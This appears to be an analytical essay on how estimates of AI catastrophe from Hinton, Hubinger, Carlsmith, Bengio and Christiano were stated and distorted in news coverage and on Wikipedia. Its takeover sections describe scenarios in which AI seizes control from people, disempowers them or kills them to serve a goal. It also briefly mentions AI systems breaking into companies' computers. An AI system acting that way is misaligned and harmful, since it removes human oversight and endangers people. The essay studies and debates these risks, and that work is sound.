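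In another case too, a forecast of when AI arrives may have become a forecast of when it kills people. On *Newsnight* in September 2026, Hinton said that he used to think 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) ("Hinton, the 'godfather of AI'"), which follows a report by Business Insider, presents these as periods within which the catastrophe could happen, but they closely resemble his forecasts for the arrival of AGI. If they were periods for the catastrophe, and he had kept his overall estimate near 15 percent, then his implied estimate of the yearly risk would have quadrupled, from about 0.4 percent (15 percent spread over 40 years) to about 1.6 percent (over ten), with no change in the widely quoted figure. If they are forecasts for the arrival of AGI, he could have changed them without changing his view of how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe.

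### From takeover to extinction

CBS interviewed Hinton again in April 2025, and this time he named the event himself, describing AI systems that become much smarter than people and "just take control away from us". He said he happened to agree with Elon Musk that the chance of this was 10 to 20 percent. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, and TechSpot quoted him in slightly different words, but both reported the event as AI taking over and kept his remark that the figure was a "wild guess".

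In the written abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton also singles out "the risk that AI will take over". In September 2026 he described to *The Atlantic* how this might happen, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said an AI much smarter than people would often take control simply because "that's the way to get stuff done", though a very benevolent one would push people aside only when its task required it. He also described AI that wants to get rid of people because it has worked out that this would serve a goal they gave it. Losing control to an AI that is just getting things done would disempower people, but not necessarily drive them extinct.

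Many retellings give the 10 to 20 percent to extinction instead:

- *The Guardian* in December 2024 had AI leading to human extinction, after a question about an AI apocalypse and an earlier estimate of a "catastrophic outcome".
- Puresource News in June 2026 had "human extinction".
- Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, had AI wiping out humanity "in the coming decades".
- 凤凰网 put the extinction of humanity in its headline in October 2026.
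- BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, had AI wiping out humanity.

Hinton has helped blur the difference between AI taking over and AI killing people. On CBS in 2025, he explained his estimate of a takeover by comparing humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub who can't be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. On *Newsnight*, he discussed the claim by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that AI had more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hinton said 10 percent didn't seem unreasonable and 1 percent would be silly, though nobody knew how to make a proper estimate.

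Since September 2026, reporters have been able to cite Hinton for a roughly 10 percent chance of extinction. Citing him for 20 percent is harder to justify, because he gave that figure for a takeover. He may well not separate the two events when asked for a number. If he does, his figures imply that at least half of all takeovers would kill everyone, a striking view that an interviewer could ask him about.

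### A guess and its critics

The most prominent attack on the figure came on 23 September 2026, when *The New York Times* published Ezra Klein's interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Klein had asked about Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of "societal collapse". This is yet another event, and many people could live through it. Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on science" or on research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific.

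Hinton had already conceded most of this. Scribner noted that Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", because there was too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. Hinton and Huang disagree about whether such a guess is worth sharing. Huang thinks sharing it does harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. Hinton told *The Guardian* in October that he was not predicting anything specific and wanted to convey that the risk was serious. He said people would not get on a bus if they were told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

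This defence supports the general warning but not the number. If Hinton only means that the risk is serious, 5 percent or 30 percent would do equally well, and nobody should treat the difference between 10 and 20 as information. His claims about the lower limit are also too confident for a wild guess. In a 2025 interview, he said that pretty much all experts would agree that the chance of a takeover was above 1 percent. Yet TechSpot noted in its report of the interview that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, had called the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023.

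凤凰网's headline on the October interview presents the 10 to 20 percent as Hinton's answer to Huang, but its account quotes Hinton as replying that he was not predicting anything.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Anyone who averages experts' published estimates needs to know whether each one is an independent impression or already takes other experts' views into account. Suppose four equally well-informed experts have thought about AI catastrophe separately. Ann puts the chance at 50 percent, and Ben, Carla and Dev each put it at 10 percent, so their independent impressions average 20 percent. A journalist who averages their published numbers could get a different result if some of them adjusted their estimates after hearing the others'.

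| What they publish | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes an independent impression | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Only Ann adjusts, to the average of all four | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| The other three move halfway towards Ann | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Everyone adjusts to the average of all four | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When only Ann adjusts, as Hinton did, the journalist counts her colleagues' opinions twice, once in their own numbers and again in hers. Their views make up three quarters of the weight in her 20 percent. All four people should count equally in the final average, but because Ann, the most worried of them, took her colleagues' views into account, her own reasoning has a weight of one sixteenth and each colleague's has five sixteenths.

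The average is instead too high when the others defer to Ann, perhaps because she has a Nobel Prize. Her reasoning then gets five eighths of the weight, and the average rises to 35 percent. That is nearly three times the average in the other case, although nobody in either case has learned anything new about AI.

If everyone adjusts fully, the average is right but the agreement is misleading. Four experts who all say 20 percent seem to have confirmed that figure independently, even though none of them reached it alone and their own views ranged from 10 to 50 percent.

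Hinton's remark about Musk is a real example of the difficulty. A list that gives 10 to 20 percent for both men may count part of one man's opinion twice, because Hinton may have allowed for Musk's estimate in his own, or Musk may have been listening to Hinton. The list appears to contain two opinions, and readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether they overlap.

An average of expert estimates is therefore better when it uses independent impressions, which for Hinton means the "more than 50 percent" that he seldom mentions. The 10 to 20 percent is more suitable for a reader who wants one person's best judgment, since it also draws on other people's thinking. Even the impressions are only partly independent, because AI researchers read the same papers and have heard one another's arguments for years.

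## An Anthropic researcher's "more than 10 percent" in September 2026

The 10 percent that Hinton discussed on *Newsnight* came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. People often credit it to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company. Hubinger published the number in one sentence on X, so his wording is easy to compare with how news outlets reported it over the next two days.

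### The posts

Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. On September 8 he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but did not say how likely they thought this was. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported that the post had more than 70 million views the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million a day later.

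Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes another post, in which Hubinger said he thought "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

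Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. He said he was writing in a personal capacity, and he gave no number.

Anthropic had not responded as a company to the resignation when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* on September 9, 2026. Neither Anthropic nor Hubinger seems to have explained the number further since.

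### What Hubinger specified

Hubinger's estimate was specific by the standards of p(doom). He named the event, gave a time window and made clear that the estimate was his own. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he credited Hubinger with at least being clear about what he meant.

The number is only a lower limit, so Hubinger could truthfully have written "more than 10 percent" whether he thought the chance was 11 percent or 60 percent. Read strictly, the word "it" could refer to the whole previous claim, that AI *could* kill all humans, but he almost certainly meant the chance that AI *will*.

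He did not say how AI would kill everyone, whether he assumed governments would do nothing, or whether he had already adjusted his estimate towards other people's, as Hinton did. His sentence contains no "if", so the 10 percent is most naturally read as his overall probability, which already accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence.

On that reading, his remark about present models makes his view more alarming. If nearly all of the danger comes from superintelligence, he must think extinction is a good deal more likely than 10 percent once superintelligence exists. If he gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving in time to matter, he has to put the chance of extinction after it arrives above 20 percent. With a 25 percent chance of arrival, that figure rises above 40 percent.

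### The coverage

TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* ("Anthropic researcher puts chance of AI 'exterminating humanity' in next decade above 10%"), a Chinese news flash, was accurate in only two paragraphs. It kept "personally", "more than", the ten-year period and the point that present models pose a low risk.

The Next Web told its readers that Hubinger had given a personal estimate and not a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements. (The article was less careful with his other claim. He had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan, and The Next Web had him saying that it was not on a path to one.)

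Most other reporters also quoted the sentence correctly somewhere in the story but changed it in a headline, an opening line or conversation. Someone who read only the headlines might have seen Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) or Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

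The table compares these with news reports. Those from large organisations include CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Those from smaller outlets are PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* and the South African site Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026).

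| Outlet | What it reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| TMTPost | Hubinger personally thinks the chance is over 10% in the next decade | Nothing |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% chance AI "could" kill all humans | The chance of an event became the chance of a possibility |
| PinkNews, headline | The same claim, inside quotation marks | As above, and a paraphrase appeared as Hubinger's own words |
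| Maxwell, for SFist | 10% chance, "without proper safeguards" | "More than" disappeared, and a condition appeared |
| Chen, for Auton AI News, headline | Coxon warns of a 10% chance by 2030 | The speaker, the date and the "more than"; the article itself has all three right |
| Leong, for HotHardware, headline | A safety researcher who quit warns AI could kill everyone by 2036 | Coxon got Hubinger's time window and the wrong job |
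| Axios, opening line | Three researchers warn AI could destroy humans "this decade" | Coxon's deadline now covered Hubinger too |
| 650 KENI, headline | AI could kill all humans "soon" | Ten years became "soon" |
| PBS News Hour, guest | "We think" there is a more than 10% chance | One person's estimate became a group's |
| PBS News Hour, host | Coxon says there is a "roughly 10 percent chance" | The speaker changed, and a lower limit became an approximation |
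| BetaKit | The company believes AI could kill all humans | Hubinger's "we" became Anthropic's position |
| Briefly News | A former employee offered "a precise probability" | Hubinger still worked there, and "more than 10" is not precise |

### Which changes matter

Some of these differences are harmless. "Over 10 percent" and "greater than 10 percent" mean the same thing. Fox Business gave the date of Coxon's post as Sunday instead of Tuesday, but that didn't mislead readers about the risk.

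The extra "could" is nearly harmless, although it changes the claim if taken literally. It is 100 percent certain that a fair coin *could* land heads ten times in a row, but the chance that it will is about 0.1 percent. People often say "there's a chance it could rain" when they mean it might rain, though, and most readers probably understood the headlines the same way. Hubinger had also used "could" himself, one sentence before the number.

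Rounding "more than 10 percent" down to 10 matters more, because it hides that he set no upper limit. Axios' phrase "non-zero chance" is much weaker still, since it would also cover one in a million.

#### The deadline

Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade" but meant different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted both men accurately, but it wrote that Hubinger worried about "this scenario", meaning Coxon's, and then gave Hubinger's number, so a reader could easily attach the 10 percent to 2030.

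If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent risk over ten years means a risk of about 4 percent by the end of 2030, so Chen's headline more than doubles the risk for that period. The true ratio depends on when Hubinger expects the danger to come. He is worried about a kind of AI that does not exist yet, so he may well put most of the risk in the later years, in which case the headline overstates the risk by even more.

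#### The safeguards

Maxwell's "without proper safeguards" is a more interesting mistake because it sounds like something Hubinger would agree with. But Hubinger attached no such condition in either post Fox Business quotes. The closest he came was saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is a reason for his estimate rather than a condition on it.

Suppose proper safeguards have an even chance of arriving in time and would remove the danger completely. A 10 percent risk without safeguards is then a 5 percent risk overall. Hubinger's 10 percent already allows for the chance that somebody finds a solution, so on the same assumptions his risk without safeguards would be 20 percent. Presenting his 10 percent as the risk without safeguards therefore halves his estimate, though it seems only to explain it. To Maxwell's credit, the article embeds Hubinger's original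 post, so readers can check what he wrote.

#### Who said it

It matters who gave the estimate because people judge the speaker's motives. According to Axios, many took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon had a defence against the marketing charge, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Anyone who thinks the 10 percent is Coxon's, or that Hubinger has also left Anthropic, will apply this defence to Hubinger, who still works there.

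On PBS, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, paraphrasing aloud, turned Hubinger's number into something "we think", which makes a personal estimate sound like a shared one. Hubinger did write "we" when he said that AI could kill all humans, but he switched to "I personally" for the number. His colleagues may have higher or lower estimates. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but did not say how concerned they are.

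The writer Cal Newport went furthest in attributing Hubinger's statement to Anthropic. His article quotes the post word for word, but its headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents one employee's fear as a corporate threat.

#### A correct quotation beside the wrong comparison

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported Hubinger's estimate accurately. Nolan then described it as close to the 10 percent median answer to the question about losing control of AI in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

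The percentages are close, but they refer to different claims. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years, whereas the survey question included disempowerment and had no deadline. Someone who gives Hubinger's outcome more than 10 percent must give the survey's at least as much, and probably a good deal more.

### Where the remark about present models went

Maxwell's first sentence includes Hubinger's view that current risks are low, ahead of the number. The view appears in the second sentence of the BBC report that GDN Online reprinted, and of a Gaydio radio news item. It appears in the seventh paragraph of the Fox Business article and near the end of TechSpot (2026). Chen, Nolan, The Next Web and Briefly News left it out.

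Without the remark, people may think Hubinger was talking about the chatbots they already use. Briefly News quotes a commenter on a CBS clip about his post who wrote, "This means it's already out of control." That is the opposite of what Hubinger said about present models. But one comment is weak evidence, and the commenter may have been thinking of the AI systems that had broken into other companies' computers that summer.

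Some journalists explained this in their own words. Geoff Bennett, the PBS host who had credited the number to Coxon, immediately added that nobody was suggesting a chatbot was out to kill everybody, and that the fear concerned a chain of events involving a much more capable future system. Axios likewise told readers in its first report that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat. Both explanations help readers more than quoting the number exactly without saying which AI it concerns.

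### Uncertainty or alarm

According to Axios, people inside the AI laboratories meant such estimates as an expression of uncertainty, but people outside increasingly heard them as "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment".

But all three researchers seem to have meant it as an alarm, so the public did not misread them by being frightened. Coxon gave up his job, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Marks wrote that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and he had signed an open letter to that effect. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning with an exclamation mark and said that his employer had no plan for the problem.

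A 10 percent risk is no less frightening when the estimate is deeply uncertain. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms might put the chance that a particular one is deadly at 10 percent, and would still be right not to eat it. But an estimate made in ignorance should change quickly when better information arrives, and nobody should treat it as a measurement.

Many people may have taken Hubinger's figure for an expert estimate. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, make that assumption when they hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science. Yet no established field has a record of predicting such a catastrophe. Briefly News misread the figure in the way Gold describes when it called it a "precise probability".

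Gold's solution is in the title, but it loses information. Without a number, Hubinger's claim would have been that AI could kill all humans, and a person can say that sincerely whether they think the chance is one in a thousand or nine in ten. The Next Web kept the information by printing the number and telling readers what kind of number it is, which took two sentences.

Politicians took the post as a reason to act. On September 9 the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational AI treaty. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders was already arranging a briefing for senators the following week.

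## Estimates built from "if" steps by Carlsmith, Bengio and Christiano

Hubinger did not explain how he arrived at "more than 10 percent". Some researchers have published their reasoning as a series of steps, each with a probability, so a reader who disagrees with the result can find the step they dispute. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in unusual detail.

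### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that would make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

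Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The last column of the table follows from his numbers.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Why it might not happen | Chance of catastrophe once this step holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | AI may not advance fast enough | 8% |
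| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work | 10% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training may remove the problem, or testing reveal it | 25% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may have prompted people to act | 38% |
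| 5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | People may regain control after the first disasters | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future | 100% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the overall figure:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Multiplying the last five numbers gives about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if the systems become feasible. Multiplying only the last three gives about 25 percent. A newspaper that printed the 25 percent without its assumptions would overstate Carlsmith's overall estimate by a factor of five.

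Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event, so "5 percent chance of extinction" would misreport his estimate.

The single figure of 5 percent doesn't show what evidence should change it. Two forecasters could both reach 5 percent for different reasons. One might give dangerous systems a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they do. The other might be certain they will arrive but give them only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the systems arrived next year, the first forecaster should raise the estimate to 50 percent, while the second would have no reason to change theirs.

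Carlsmith invited readers to replace his 65 percent for the first step with their own forecast. Someone now certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can use 100 percent, which raises the overall estimate from 5 to 8 percent. The result should probably be higher if the systems arrive early, because there would be more years before 2070 for things to go wrong. A reader who has seen only the 5 percent figure can't make this adjustment.

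Even the overall figure understates Carlsmith's full p(doom). He called the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and everything after 2070.

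Carlsmith did not think his estimate was stable. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood, and using his highest plausible values for the steps gave about 40 percent.

#### The later revision

In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent but gave no new probabilities for the individual steps.

If Carlsmith had become certain that the systems would be feasible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, but kept his old numbers for the other steps, the product would have risen only to 9.9 percent. He must therefore have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps, or have given more weight to catastrophes that don't follow the six steps. Expecting faster progress in AI probably doesn't fully explain the change.

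### Do more steps make the answer too low?

A common objection to such estimates is that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Carlsmith discusses this objection and cites Yudkowsky, who calls the error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

One possible cause is that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for a step will get at most 73 percent for an event with three steps, 53 percent for one with six and 35 percent for one with ten. The estimate then depends on how many steps the forecaster used, even if every step is nearly certain.

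People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careful world, each of three failures has a 20 percent chance, and in a careless world each has an 80 percent chance. Each failure is 50 percent likely at the outset, so a forecaster who multiplies the three probabilities gets 12.5 percent. But the first failure is evidence that the world is careless, so the second becomes 68 percent likely and, if that happens too, the third becomes about 76 percent likely. The correct answer is 26 percent, more than double the forecaster's. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because he estimates each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. But a person estimating the fifth probability may still picture today's world rather than one in which AI has just done a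 trillion dollars of damage.

As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps. He gave a 65 percent chance that the systems become feasible, 35 percent that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 20 percent that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5 percent. He also reworded both versions to estimate the chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe, and got about 95 percent.

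The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Carlsmith had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. A better test would randomly assign people the short or long version, as AI Impacts did with its survey questions, and compare their estimates.

His other replies are stronger. A single estimate for the whole catastrophe still depends on a series of events, and a forecaster who doesn't notice how many there are may set it too high. Some events do require many steps, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Carlsmith also felt that his argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that such predictions are usually wrong, which is a reason to think 5 percent is too high.

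The objection is a good reason to distrust the 5 percent, but not to stop publishing the steps. A critic who thinks 40 percent is too low for the fifth step can work out how much a higher number would change the final estimate, which isn't possible with Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" because it isn't broken into steps.

### Bengio's 20 percent

In July 2023 the Australian broadcaster ABC asked Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, for his p(doom). He said he got "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". ABC reported that he based this on several inputs. Two of them were a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years and a chance above 50 percent that people or AI systems would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

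Those two inputs multiply to more than 25 percent, so they can't be the whole calculation. The missing part is probably the chance that humanity defends itself. In June 2023, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, had proposed a formula with four probabilities:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
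- B: given A, someone deliberately gives such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: given A, someone instructs such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent once A has happened. If each has a 30 percent chance, the bracket comes to 51 percent. But if the same careless conditions always produced both together, the correct figure would be 30 percent.

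The two inputs ABC reported roughly match A and the term in square brackets. If Bengio used this formula to reach 20 percent, he must have put the chance of defences failing at between 40 and 80 percent, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 both equal 0.2.

If the whole 20 percent that ABC quoted comes from futures in which AI reaches human level within the decade, and those futures have a 50 percent chance, then the chance of catastrophe in them is 40 percent. Someone who became convinced in 2026 that human-level AI would arrive before 2033, but otherwise agreed with Bengio's reasoning, should therefore estimate the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent.

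Bengio's 20 percent may also assume no new regulation. He defined all four probabilities on the assumption of "no structural and relevant regulatory change", and said that the formula gives the risk if people do not take the danger seriously enough ahead of time. If he made the same assumption in the interview and expected new regulation to help, his overall estimate would have been below 20 percent. ABC's list of inputs does not mention regulation, so it is unclear whether the assumption applies.

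The event Bengio estimates is also broad. In the FAQ, he counts severe damage to human rights and democracy among the catastrophic harms that concern him, alongside outcomes in which a large share of humanity dies. Two years later, Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the destruction of democracies less radical than extinction but "still catastrophic". If Anyone Builds It, which includes Bengio's 2023 comments in its collection, defines p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". A reader who applied that definition to Bengio's 20 percent would probably have a worse event in mind than he did.

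Fortune also quoted Bengio as saying that even a 1 percent chance of such events would be unacceptable. That is a view about how much risk to tolerate, and it doesn't show whether he had lowered his estimate.

### Two headlines for Paul Christiano

In April 2023, the hosts of the podcast Bankless asked Christiano about the chances of doom in *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*. He gave a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead.

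Some listeners misinterpreted the numbers, so on 27 April Christiano published separate estimates for outcomes that people tend to confuse. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that humans build takes over | 15% |
| That AI does not take over, but smarter AI that it builds does | 7% |
| **Any AI takeover** | **22%** |
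| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for other reasons such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

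The events overlap, so the figures in bold can't be added together. The 46 percent is the sum of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for mass death without a takeover and 15 percent for other ways of ruining the future.

Christiano's two podcast numbers differ because they were estimates for different events. The "50-50" is close to the list's 46 percent for an irreversibly damaged future, and the 10 to 20 percent range includes its 11 percent for a narrower event, a takeover that kills most people.

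On 3 May, six days after he published the list, the two numbers appeared in different headlines. Bove, in *Fortune*, used the 10 to 20 percent, correctly described the event as a takeover with many or most humans dead, and also quoted the 50-50 estimate. Cuthbertson (2023), *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, in *The Independent*, explained that the 50 percent applied once AI reached human level but left out the 10 to 20 percent. Someone who saw both headlines could reasonably have thought that one publication had misquoted him or that he had changed his mind.

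Just before giving the 50 percent, Cuthbertson also wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of AI leading to "the destruction of humanity". On Christiano's list, mass death accounts for only 20 of the 46 percentage points he assigned to an irreversibly messed-up future. The other 26 points, more than half, cover futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

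Describing Christiano as a creator of ChatGPT gave the number extra authority. He had left OpenAI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, but the description has some basis. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and NIST (2024), the US standards agency, credits him with pioneering work on training AI through human feedback.

Other outlets also chose the higher number. The headline of Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) had no condition. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* took the story from Business Insider and reported about a 50 percent chance of "the doom of humankind". When Christiano joined the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, a year later, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) said he had once predicted a 50 percent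 chance that AI development "would end in doom for humanity". This description omitted both the condition and the lower number, although the full list had been public for almost a year.

#### What Christiano's list still leaves uncertain

Christiano's estimates already allow for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. When a commenter asked about a world without such efforts, he said he would put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50 percent, compared with 15 percent in the list. He added that it was unclear what would count as such a world, partly because voluntary measures are hard to distinguish from government regulation.

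Several of Christiano's estimates cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so converting them into estimates for 2050 or 2100 requires a forecast of when it will arrive.

He also warned readers against taking the numbers too seriously, saying they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent was related to his work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. The difference between 46 and 50 percent is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between 46 and 11 percent is, because those two figures are for different events.

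Christiano and Hubinger both commented on drafts of Carlsmith's report, so averaging the three men's estimates may count some of the same reasoning more than once.

### Wikipedia's column of numbers

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table listing 39 people's estimates in a single column headed "P(doom)". The conditions, events and time windows for these estimates are mostly in footnotes or missing.

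Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, is listed at 50 percent as of October 2026, with the footnote "If artificial superintelligence is created." Hubinger is listed at more than 10 percent, with a footnote limiting the estimate to human extinction within a decade. The two numbers are hardly comparable, although the column makes Irving look up to five times as worried as Hubinger. If Irving gave superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years, and thought half of the resulting catastrophes would be extinctions within that time, his equivalent of Hubinger's estimate would be 7.5 percent.

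The table lists Christiano's estimate as 50 percent and dates it to 3 May 2023, the day of the headlines. A footnote restores some of the detail from his list, giving about 50 percent for an irreversibly damaged future and about 20 percent each for takeover and "human extinction". But Christiano had written about *most* humans dying, which he explained as more than half, so the footnote replaces one of his events with a more extreme one.

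Bengio's footnote gives the two inputs that ABC reported, so a careful reader could notice that they come to more than 20 percent. The footnote leaves out his formula's assumption that there will be no new regulation.

The table lists Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, at "10-90%", which looks like an extremely uncertain estimate. The footnote quotes him saying that, in a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90. The table presents his opinion about which estimates are reasonable in that scenario as his own p(doom).

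Some dates are also unreliable, and nine entries have none. The estimate of about 5 to 50 percent from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is dated May 2025, but its cited source is a 2011 interview. A reader studying how AI researchers' views have changed since ChatGPT would wrongly count Legg's estimate as one made after its release.

The table lists both of Hinton's figures in the main column, labelled as his independent impression and his all-things-considered estimate. It omits Carlsmith, who published a probability and a reason for every step.

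## Estimates in the US Senate and in arguments over policy

Legislators can affect some of the steps in estimates like Carlsmith's and Bengio's, for instance by requiring companies to test AI systems before releasing them. US senators have heard estimates of AI catastrophe since at least 2023, but usually as a single number without the steps behind it.

### Bengio's factor of 100

In July 2023, the month of his ABC interview, Bengio testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Amodei and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Bengio said that by his calculations, "the right things in terms of regulation" could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100".

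Senators rarely hear estimates like Bengio's hundredfold cut in risk, which are closer to what they need than a p(doom). But he did not say how high the risk was before the cut. A hundredfold cut removes almost 20 percentage points from a 20 percent risk, but less than one point from a 1 percent risk. The 20 percent he gave in the ABC interview can't simply serve as the starting figure, because it also covered people turning AI against humanity, and he warned the senators that bad actors would not follow the rules anyway.

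It is also unclear which rules he meant by "the right things". Amodei wanted compulsory testing and auditing of new models. Russell wanted the government to take any system that broke certain rules off the market until its maker could show that it would never break them again. Bengio suggested that companies stop publishing large pretrained models, which anyone can cheaply adapt for harmful purposes. Each measure would reduce the risk by a different amount.

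### Schumer's question

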